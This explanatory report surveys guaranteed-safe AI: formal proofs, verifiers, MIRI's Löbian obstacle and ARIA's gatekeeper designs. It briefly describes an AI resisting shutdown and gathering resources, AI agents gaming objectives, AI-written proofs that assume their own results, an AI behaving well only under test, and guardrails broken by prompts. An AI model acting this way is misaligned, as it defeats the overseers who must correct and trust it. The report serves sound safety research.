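# The Guaranteed-Safe AI Coalition and Its Place in AI Alignment

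## What a mathematical safety guarantee is

Guaranteed-safe AI (GSAI) is a family of approaches to AI safety that seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. It is a small part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Most alignment work relies on training and testing and offers no proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name and a common design. In this design, a verifier checks the AI against a mathematical description of its surroundings and a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.

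The idea comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, given a formal model of that system. Engineers have applied it to railway control, an airborne collision-avoidance system and operating-system kernels. A machine with a single valve can show what such a proof covers.

### A tank and its proof

Water flows into a tank at a steady rate. Once per time step a controller reads the level, and if the level is above an alarm mark, it opens a valve that lets out a fixed quantity. Sofronie-Stokkermans (2019), in *Parametric Systems*, opens with this example; the numbers here are invented. The tank overflows above 100 centimetres and the alarm mark is at 80. Inflow adds 10 centimetres per step, and the open valve removes 15. Writing L for the level now and L′ for the level one step later, the model is:

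- if L > 80, then L′ = L + 10 − 15
- if L ≤ 80, then L′ = L + 10

The property to prove is that L ≤ 100 at every step. Simulation cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many steps and starting levels. A proof instead uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on. Here L ≤ 100 can itself serve as the invariant, provided the tank starts at or below 100.

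If the level is above 80 but no higher than 100, the valve is open and the level falls by 5, to at most 95. If the level is 80 or less, the valve is shut and the level rises by 10, to at most 90. There are no other cases, so the tank never overflows.

Sofronie-Stokkermans derives the exact conditions the numbers must meet for this argument to work. Inflow must not exceed either outflow or the distance between the alarm mark and the rim. If either condition fails, the tank overflows in a single step from some permitted level.

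The safety property is often too weak to be its own invariant. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a bouncing ball that should never rise above the height H from which it fell. Knowing that the ball is below H now doesn't prove that it will stay there, since it may be moving upwards fast. The invariant therefore relates the ball's height x to its speed v and the gravitational acceleration g: 2gx = 2gH − v², with x never below zero. Since v² cannot be negative, x cannot exceed H. Much of the skill in formal verification lies in finding such invariants.

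Suppose silt builds up in the tank's real valve, so that it removes 5 centimetres per step instead of 15. The level climbs from 81 to 86, 91, 96 and then 101, and water runs over the rim even though the valve is wide open. The proof is still correct, but it is about a tank whose valve removes 15 centimetres per step.

A more cautious engineer could assume less about the inflow, letting it be anything from 0 to 15 centimetres at each step, and the same two-case proof would still work. Such a model is a sound overapproximation if it allows everything the real system does, even if it also allows much that the real system never does. But allowing more behaviour can make a proof impossible. If the inflow is 10 centimetres and the valve may remove anything from 5 to 15, the tank can overflow in the model.

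### Three gaps

The silted valve exposed a gap between the model and the world, but there is also a gap between what people want and what the specification states. The tank's owner presumably wants water as well as a dry floor, yet a controller that permanently shuts the inlet satisfies "L ≤ 100", as does a hole in the bottom of the tank. This gap is much wider for AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves ask how anyone would formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice, when the harm may depend on facts outside the conversation.

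There is also a gap between the specification and the implementation, the code that actually runs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a case from April 2026. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program with machine-checked proofs. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for data under a gigabyte. The blogger had another AI agent fuzz the program by running it on masses of mutated inputs. More than 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed a crash in the archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about, and a memory overflow in the underlying runtime software, which all the proofs assumed was correct.

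seL4 is an operating-system kernel with proofs down to its C code, and its developers list what those proofs depend on in *What the Proofs Assume*. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code for one processor family, some 1,200 lines of boot code, and hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts. Somebody could in principle verify the assembly and boot code. The hardware assumption is different because it is about the physical world, where the page says even mathematical proof gives no absolute guarantees.

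Platzer makes the same point by noting that renaming the bouncing-ball model "car" and repeating the proof would not make any car safer. His partial remedy is a runtime monitor, a small verified program that compares measurements with the model and triggers a safe fallback when they disagree. A real ball would set off the monitor in his example, because the model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. In the silted tank, the model predicts that the level will fall from 81 to 76, but it actually rises to 86, so a monitor would detect the mismatch three steps before the overflow. Whether that leaves enough time to prevent the overflow depends on what the fallback can do.

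*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, traces the difficulty to substantial gaps between properties and specification, specification and implementation, and implementation and reality. The coalition's main dispute with its critics became how far anyone can close the last gap for an AI acting in the world.

### Checking the proof

A proof method is sound if everything it proves is true of the model, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Safety depends on soundness, because an unsound tool may approve an unsafe system. A sound but incomplete tool sometimes fails to verify a safe system, which is less serious. The scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reflect this difference. A tool earns 10 points for a correct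 verdict, gets none for "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong verdict.

A typical task in that competition is to prove that no change to an image below a given size will alter the label that a neural network assigns to it. This is far from proving that an AI agent is harmless, and soundness is hard to achieve even for this task. *SoundnessBench* (2024) used 26 networks trained to contain hidden counterexamples, inputs known to break the property, to expose real bugs in leading tools, including α,β-CROWN, which took first place in 2026. Many tools' proofs also apply to exact real numbers, whereas computers round, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts very close to the boundary can depend on the rounding. They call neural-network verification an open problem. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and found that scaling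 to large models and real-world validation remain weaknesses.

In ordinary mathematics and software, people usually address doubts about a proof by using a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq. The author writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel has to be small because the reliability of every check depends on it. In KeYmaera X, the prover that Platzer describes, the critical core is under 2,000 lines. Some tools also produce a proof certificate, a record that an independent program can check, so that users don't have to trust whoever produced it. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding it may take enormous effort. Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code.

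This asymmetry matters for GSAI because it allows an untrusted AI to write the proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. The system is designed on the assumption that any agent may be wrong or may be gaming its objective. Its checkers may reject a correct certificate, which reduces coverage but never compromises soundness. People still have to review the specifications.

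Users still have to trust the proof checker and the tools around it, and that trust can be misplaced. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 AI-written Lean proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a mismatch in a function that cuts up strings. The answer was an empty string under Lean's logical definition, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Any theorem, including Fermat's, follows from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, because the bogus proof relied on an extra axiom that accepts the results of compiled code. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms reveals this dependence. Kernels can have faults too, and Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports one soundness bug, since fixed, that was found during work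 on a verified second checker. The Lean reference manual now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends building the proof in a sandbox, exporting it, and comparing the proved statement with a trusted copy. Users must still judge for themselves whether the statement means what they think it means, because no checker can verify that.

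### Proofs, bounds and estimates

The tank proof shows that overflow never happens in the model. A weaker result is a proved bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to calculate one. If the model is wrong at any one step with probability at most ε, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and n is a thousand, that is about 99.9%. The calculation is sound, but ε has to be estimated from evidence, which for a valve would be the service records of other valves.

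An estimate from tests is weaker still. The position paper gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, and concludes that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But if failures occur independently at a constant rate, a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, and ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. The estimate also stops being valid if conditions change, for instance if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

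A proved bound can be wrong only if the proof or one of its assumptions is wrong, whereas an estimate can be wrong by chance even when all its assumptions are true.

### What most alignment research does instead

Most work on today's large AI systems does not aim for proofs or proved bounds. In the best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second network scores highly. This provides statistical evidence that the system behaves better, on average, on inputs like those in training. Dalrymple and colleagues object that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of human data would not identify a single underlying set of preferences, and that a system may learn something other than the intended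 goal.

Behavioural evaluations test the finished system. Developers and outside testers give it set tasks, measure what it can do, and try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). A failure found this way is conclusive, but a clean result is an estimate that holds only for inputs similar to those tried. According to the position paper, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. An AI that could recognise a test might also behave well only while being tested.

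Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns inside a network correspond to which concepts or computations, often by altering a pattern and seeing how the output changes. This gives partial evidence about the network's mechanisms. It can reveal why a system behaves as it does, and perhaps how it would behave in untested situations, but the parts researchers have not yet explained may be the ones that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a better understanding of these mechanisms could support stronger numerical bounds.

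These criticisms come from people arguing for an alternative, and the mainstream methods have the advantage of working on the real system. In the tank example, someone who filled the real tank and watched it for an hour would have caught the silted valve, which the proof could never have revealed.

### The coalition

In this report, "the coalition" means the loose network of authors, organisers, funders and institutions that promoted guaranteed-safe AI from 2023 on. It never became an organisation and had no formal membership. Its best-known document is the position paper of May 2024, whose seventeen authors came mainly from two rather separate fields, AI and formal methods. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, and his co-authors included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist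 Max Tegmark. Sanjit Seshia, Clark Barrett and Alessandro Abate had long experience in formal methods. Ben Goldhaber and Nora Ammann came from small AI safety organisations. Christian Szegedy, then at xAI, was the only author who listed a frontier AI company as his employer.

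## Before 2023: earlier hopes for proof in AI alignment

People were trying to use proof in AI safety well over a decade before the coalition formed. Some worried about AI that rewrites itself and wanted each version to prove the next one safe. Others were verification researchers who hoped to extend their tools to machines that learn, such as self-driving cars.

### Building safe AI in stages

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, was lecturing on self-improving AI by 2007, according to the list of talks on his website, Self-Aware Systems. He thought that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to protect itself. *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (Omohundro, 2011) gives the example of a robot whose only aim is to beat strong chess players. The robot will resist shutdown because it can't play chess while it is off, and it will try to get more hardware and make more copies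 of itself to serve the same aim.

Omohundro expected that people would need AI's help to design adequate safeguards, which meant relying on the technology they were trying to make safe. His answer was to work in stages. Engineers would first build a limited system, S₁, on ordinary hardware, and prove that it:

- runs only on specified hardware and uses only specified resources
- shuts down reliably under specified conditions
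- improves itself only in specified ways
- starts no other computation that would break these rules.

S₁ would then help design hardware that is easier to model formally, along with a successor, S₂, that has fewer restrictions and stronger guarantees. S₂ would help design S₃, and so on. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compares this to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is complete. Ancient builders supported the stones on a wooden form and removed it at the end.

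The listed properties concern what a program does inside a computer, so one can at least imagine proving them. But S₁ was also supposed to help model human values and design a "global immune system" against dangerous AI, and Omohundro had no comparable list of properties for those jobs. He acknowledged that a model can differ from the world, and warned on one of his slides that proofs are only as good as the model's accuracy. He returned to the idea in 2023, in a paper with Max Tegmark.

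### The Löbian obstacle

The plan depends on one system being able to show that a more capable successor is trustworthy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, worked on this problem for years.

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the appeal of proof in a 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reproduces. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Other kinds of checking get less reliable with repetition. If an AI rewrites itself a thousand times and each check has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a disaster, the chance of getting through all the rewrites safely is about 37%.

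To study the problem, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described "tiling agents" in 2013, which build successors like themselves that build further successors, repeating like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, which includes the standard axioms of arithmetic, and acts only when it can prove in T that the action will achieve its goal. The agent is considering building a successor that also reasons in T and follows the same rule.

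1. The agent needs a proof that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.
2. It can't go through the successor's actions one by one, because the successor is supposed to think of things that the agent cannot. It knows only that the successor will act after finding a proof in T that the action achieves the goal.
3. So the agent needs to know that such proofs can be trusted. Writing □X for "T proves X", it needs □X → X for every statement X that the successor might rely on.
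4. By Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states in this form, T proves □X → X only if T already proves X.
5. The agent can therefore trust the successor's conclusions only where T lets it prove them directly. It cannot give the successor a general licence to act.

Löb's theorem is surprising because □X → X looks like a harmless expression of confidence in one's own reasoning. The proof assumes that T proves □X → X and uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent in T to □L → X, or "if T proves L, then X".

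- If T proved L, it would prove □L → X. It would also prove □L, since T can verify its own proofs. Together these give X. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □X.
- Combining this with □X → X, T proves □L → X.
- But that is just L, so T proves L.
- T therefore proves □L as well, and from □L → X it follows that T proves X.

If X is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove that it will never derive 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The argument needs only a few basic assumptions about provability, and many logics of knowledge and belief share them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several logics commonly used in game theory and computer science become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and proposes two replacements.

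If the agent reasons in a stronger system that can prove T sound, its successor has to use T and the next successor something weaker still, so every generation can prove less than the one before. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that an AI considering changes to its own code can't affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses. The AI could limit its successor to proving theorems for it, or restrict which parts of its own code it may rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent could justify activating the next and none fell below a fixed level of deductive power.

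The obstacle matters less for GSAI than it might seem. People who use T to check one proof about one program already believe T is sound, and they don't need T to prove its own soundness. The difficulty arises when an agent must endorse in advance every proof another agent might find.

It also depends on the agent acting only on proofs. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observed that agents reasoning with probabilities avoid it, though he didn't show that such agents could trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch the first basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard objected more broadly that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. An agent that proves things about its surroundings must still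 start from assumed probabilities, so he saw no reason to think its proofs more reliable than a statistical calculation.

MIRI claimed less for proof than its reputation suggested. By 2013 its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", because a formal specification of friendliness might leave out something important and the proof might contain a mistake. As an example, they cited Michael Rabin's 1979 proof that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring large numbers. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. MIRI's summary was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and its staff were sure that an AI without a proof would fail. They didn't expect to verify a whole AI either, and mentioned verifying only its top layer of control as one possibility.

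### Verifying machines that learn

Verification reached a wider audience in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial. The accompanying research priorities document defined verification as checking whether engineers had built the system right, and validity as checking whether they had built the right system. It also noted that Gödel's results would complicate the verification of systems that modify themselves. Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

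The most detailed academic programme came from Berkeley the following year, in Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It starts from the three inputs a formal verification tool needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. Engineers can usually supply all three for a cache protocol or a device driver. The paper lists five challenges in verifying AI and gives a principle for meeting each.

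| Challenge | Difficulty with AI | Proposed principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | In city traffic, nobody can list all the relevant variables | Identify the assumptions the system relies on, monitor them, and keep gathering data |
| Writing the specification | Nobody has a formal definition of what counts as a pedestrian in an image | Specify the behaviour of the whole system, and use numerical measures as well as yes-or-no properties |
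| Modelling the system | A neural network is large and may change as it learns | Build simpler abstractions of it, and have it explain its outputs |
| Efficient computation | Tools must handle probabilities and continuous motion, and generate realistic test data | Develop randomised and quantitative methods |
| Correct design from the start | No theory covers designs that mix learning and non-learning parts | Synthesise components against specifications, and combine checks at design time with checks at run time |

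The environment was the hardest to deal with. Engineers normally handle uncertainty with a sound overapproximation, a model that includes everything the environment could do and possibly more. But a model of rush-hour traffic that allows every driver to do anything will include many crashes that would never happen, and the tool will report them all. As with the tank's unreliable valve, the model is then too loose to prove anything.

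Seshia and colleagues were more hopeful about specifications. Engineers could require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, which is easy to write down and avoids having to define "pedestrian". But the car's sensors still have to detect the object, so some of the difficulty moves from the specification to the assumptions about perception. The researchers wanted the car to monitor these assumptions while driving and to hand over to a simpler, verified backup system when necessary. They doubted that anyone could make an autonomous car correct entirely by design.

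The programme's examples were cars, and it offered no plan for an AI more intelligent than its designers. But it gave formal-methods researchers a shared description of the problem. *Trustworthy AI* (2020), by the longtime formal-methods researcher Jeannette Wing, drew on it to describe how verification would have to change for AI. Two of the programme's three inputs, the environment model and the specification, reappear in the position paper Seshia later co-wrote.

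### Is safety undecidable?

Some critics thought that mathematics ruled out such programmes. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length.

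*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether running a program would harm people. If we add a harmful action after the last step of any program, the combined program does harm exactly when the original program stops. The procedure would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, which Turing and Church had shown to be impossible.

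That result covers programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible operations is harmful. They dismiss formal verification, arguing that it works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the world.

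Similar ideas had appeared earlier. According to Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, Legg once thought he had a sketch of a proof that provably Friendly AI was impossible. But the containment paper drew wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021, and researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) wrote a reply.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion that superintelligence cannot be contained. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers only need to know about a particular program, which they can design so that its properties are easy to prove. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical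 statement. Engineers could also avoid the assumption about simulating arbitrary programs by building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

The reply is correct. A sound but incomplete verifier also never has to decide the hard cases, because it can reject any program it fails to prove safe. Seshia and colleagues had reached a similar position. They acknowledged that verifying AI-based systems is undecidable in general, and recommended looking for manageable classes of problem or accepting methods that don't always give a right answer.

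However, the reply doesn't show that anyone can build a powerful AI whose safety is easy to prove. CSER's researchers concede that complex programs may have consequences that nobody foresees in practice. The inner workings of large neural networks come from training, and nobody designs them to make proofs easy. This is an engineering obstacle, and computability theory is of little help in judging how large it is.

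In 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, revived the argument in a different form with a new proof. He drew on Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that for any finite set of guardrails on an AI system, some prompt will make the system disregard them. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that the proof gives attackers no method for finding that prompt.

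Like the containment argument, Vassilev's result derives a general limit from the logic of the 1930s and establishes that a failure exists without locating it in any real product. But Rice's theorem is about one procedure facing all possible programs, whereas Vassilev's proof is already about a single guarded system, facing all possible prompts. CSER's advice to concentrate on a particular system is therefore not enough to answer the proof.

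Vassilev's proof relies on the richness of human language, which gives an attacker endless ways to disguise a harmful request. The tank controller also follows a finite set of rules, but its only input is a number, and the two-case proof covers every number it could receive within the model. A filter that refused every prompt would also be unbreakable, though useless. The result undermines hopes of guaranteeing that a chatbot will never give harmful answers, but it has much less bearing on a system with a narrow, formally described set of inputs and actions. Vassilev recommends constant adversarial testing, continual updates, and preparations to limit the damage, until finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford.

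### A debate about careers

In June 2020 the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours suggested formal verification as a possibly promising career path, partly because proof assistants might help with AI alignment. Quinn Dougherty, who enjoyed working with proof assistants and would later write a newsletter on GSAI, examined the suggestion in 2021 and was pessimistic, estimating a two-thirds to three-quarters chance that expertise in verification tools was not a route to reducing existential risk from AI.

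Much depended on whether anyone could say what safety means. Dougherty distinguished three possibilities:

- **Formally specifiable safety:** people eventually write down what safe behaviour is, and find a version that a computer can work with.
- **Informally specifiable safety:** people write it down, but no computational version exists, or producing one takes so much effort that nobody does.
- **Non-specifiable safety:** people never manage to write it down at all.

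Verification tools help directly only if safety can be formally specified. Dougherty leaned towards the view that it can't, and thought those who disagreed needed to describe a concrete disaster that depended on whether a program met its specification. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) calls for "provably beneficial" machines, so it seemed a natural place to look. Dougherty found principles there that might one day become a specification, but no work for a verification specialist to do.

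Another worry was that software companies might ignore even an important proof. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, had admitted in 1995 that programs had grown very large and critical without causing the kind of trouble these methods were supposed to prevent. One commenter, who had used machine learning for formal verification before moving to alignment, thought most people good enough to do that earlier work would do more good working directly on alignment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had taken a similar view, and was more interested in what AI components should guarantee than in better tools for proving that they did.

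Dougherty also objected that human labour limited how much software anyone could verify. The largest verified project Dougherty had heard of was seL4, at 8,700 lines of C. AI-written proofs, which take less human labour, have since weakened that objection, as lean-zip illustrates, but they do not supply a specification of safe behaviour.

### Why the hopes faded

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), published that December, announced a change of course. It quotes MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that a major project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Soares was referring to unpublished research that began in 2017, not to the proof-based work. That research aimed to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align, without relying on gradient descent, the method that trains modern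 neural networks. MIRI's work on the theory of agents continued.

Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or mistakes in the theory. He was clearer that the field had a deadline, which he thought was the arrival of human-level AI, and that research too slow to meet it should give way to something else. This reasoning counted against any plan to rebuild AI on foundations that people could reason about mathematically, including Omohundro's stages.

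MIRI's public research had by then also moved somewhat away from agents that act only on proofs. The work it highlighted in 2020 included infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. MIRI still publicized work in logic, and its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Critch used it to study cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, which is a very different task from certifying that an AI is safe.

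Opinions inside MIRI about which of its work had been worthwhile remained mixed. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee, speaking personally, called the theoretical work on agents a clear success for its time but said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares now reject the demand for proof. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will behave well, because the people writing the proof might be wrong about how the world works. Their example is the "rowhammer" attack. A proof based on a computer's circuit diagram might show that a program can never alter a certain memory cell, yet rapidly changing the cells on either side can disturb it electrically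 and flip its contents. They add that they wouldn't insist on proof even if it were available, since society is right to take some risks. They want AI developers to stop because they expect disaster by default, and they think people can see this without a proof.

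## 2022 to early 2024: the two founding proposals

Two years after MIRI announced its change of strategy, David Dalrymple published a new plan for controlling powerful AI by proof. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, later built a research programme on it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published a separate plan in September 2023. Neither plan requires an AI to certify its own successors as safe, the requirement that had led to MIRI's Löbian obstacle. In both, people decide what counts as safe, an untrusted AI looks for the proofs, and a simple program checks them. Dalrymple's proofs are about how an AI system will affect its surroundings, while Tegmark and Omohundro's are mainly about programs and the machines that run them.

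### The Open Agency Architecture

The name "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, then a colleague of Dalrymple's at Oxford. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* argues for having people guide AI systems that do the planning and the work, rather than giving consequential tasks to a single opaque agent. In December 2022, Dalrymple, writing as davidad, turned this idea into a detailed design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted AI to help end the "acute risk period", when somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous system. The design was a stopgap to hold off disaster while people worked out what an AI should ultimately value.

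It separates learning about the world from planning, and planning from acting. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has a similar separation, and Dalrymple thought it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, so he saw no reason to assume that one large network doing everything would always be more capable. The plan has roughly five steps:

1. People and AI build a world model. AI "modellers" draft it from scientific data, and human experts review each change, much as programmers review code. Some modellers look for scenarios that the model allows but that scientists would find very surprising.
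2. Stakeholders state what they want. Other AI services help them express it in the formal language of the world model, and look for outcomes that satisfy the formal statement but that people would hate.
3. An AI searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A verified simulator works out how badly each candidate could go wrong in the model. AI may suggest where the simulator should look first, which affects its speed but never its correctness.
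4. A program proposes a compromise between the stakeholders' wishes, and the stakeholders decide, perhaps by a vote, whether to deploy the policy.
5. The policy runs for a limited period, perhaps some decades, and delegates detailed work to narrower AI systems with much shorter time limits.

The world model in this plan is a set of probability distributions, and a policy passes only if it does well under every one. Suppose a tank has two emergency valves and overflows if both jam. Engineers know only that each valve has between a 0.1% and a 0.4% chance of jamming in a given year. If the valves jam independently, the chance of an overflow is at most 0.4% of 0.4%, or 16 in a million. But the same silt might block both valves, and if the model allows for that, the best available bound is 0.4%, which is 250 times higher. Under pure worst-case reasoning, no proof of safety exists, because both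 valves can jam.

A commenter on the post illustrated the hope with an AI that must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else of consequence. If its policy contains a hidden harmful trick, the trick should show up in at least one model in the set, and the policy will fail. But the set must also exclude extremely improbable events, such as certain movements of heat, or no useful policy will pass. The commenter said that the plan depends heavily on this balance, and that if it is achievable, there should be a small working example. Dalrymple apparently agreed and intended to produce one.

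He was looking for a property much weaker than human morality but strong enough to rule out killing everyone, and perhaps to guarantee a minimum standard of living. He compared it to bright lines in law, and didn't expect people to formalise everything they value. He hoped to base the property on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on the boundaries that separate people and other agents from their surroundings.

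Dalrymple thought that if any of his assumptions was false, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for the proof search, because if the search finds no proof, nobody deploys a policy. It is less convincing for the world model, because leaving out an important danger makes the proof easier, and the proof will not reveal the omission. The modellers that look for surprising scenarios are better suited to finding events the model wrongly allows than events it wrongly excludes.

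### ARIA's first thesis

By 2023 Dalrymple was a programme director at ARIA. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), he accepted that verifying a fully general AI might be impossible, and proposed using such an AI to find certifiable solutions to specific problems. Little other research took this approach, and fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned proof or similar formal methods. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the thesis for a programme that ARIA backed with £59 million. He added a note to the 2022 post saying that the thesis had largely superseded it.

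The thesis describes a "gatekeeper", a workflow for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. AI models of roughly human-level ability help experts write the world model and the safety specification, and people audit every change. Dalrymple calls these audited models the root of trust, and for that reason he wants a modelling language that people can read. Training then produces an autonomous system that is as easy as possible to verify, and another AI, potentially far beyond human ability, searches for a proof certificate. A verified checker has to accept a statement of this form:

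For every environment C in the family I, the probability that the system behaves unsafely in C is at most p.

A behavioural evaluation estimates the same kind of probability from a finite list of questions. The family I can be infinite, but it contains only environments that somebody has modelled.

In Dalrymple's example of a specification, the AI must have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The comparison holds everything else fixed, so the AI is not blamed for a storm that would have struck anyway. An AI that does nothing meets this requirement, so the design also needs a specification of success at the task. The requirement does not count disasters the AI could have prevented. It also rules out a hospital system that would save hundreds of patients but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming a single healthy one.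 These choices may be reasonable, but they are moral ones, and stakeholders would have to make them before any proof could begin.

The thesis lists many kinds of certificate, including one called a reach-avoid supermartingale. In simplified form, this gives every state of the system a danger score, which is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected score never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is no greater than the score at the start. A starting score of 0.0001 therefore guarantees a risk of at most one in 10,000. The checker only has to confirm the one-step condition for every state, not simulate whole runs. The AI can guess the scores, because bad ones will fail the check.

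In the main "gatekeeper" design, the certificate covers the whole system before deployment, not each action. Checking each action is an option for systems that are hard to certify in one piece. Before an action goes ahead, a fast verifier must show that a simple backup controller could still very probably bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already shown that it can very probably reach a safe state. In the tank, for example, the AI could let the level rise only while an emergency drain could still prevent an overflow.

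Dalrymple organised the programme around three common doubts: that nobody can specify real-world safety, that an AI trained to meet a specification can't compete with one that isn't, and that nobody would use such an AI even if it could compete. Separate teams would work on modelling tools, machine learning and applications. For the applications, he wanted problems that scientists already understand and where small disturbances don't make the outcome unpredictable, such as balancing an electricity grid. Choosing such problems gives the programme a fair chance of success, but success with a grid would be only weak evidence that the method could contain a superhuman agent in a less predictable environment. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a later shift towards tools and cybersecurity.

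The thesis also has a strategic aim. Dalrymple described a simplified game in which rival developers choose whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. This restricted use would have to end the acute risk period in less than 15 years and meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Under some plausible assumptions, he argued, each developer would then do best by keeping to an agreement to restrict use as long as the others did.

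He also saw a danger in success, because a method for making AI meet any specification would work equally well for a malicious one. So he wanted the machine-learning team to guard its methods closely and a panel of stakeholders to decide on every release.

### Proof-carrying code and the hardware to enforce it

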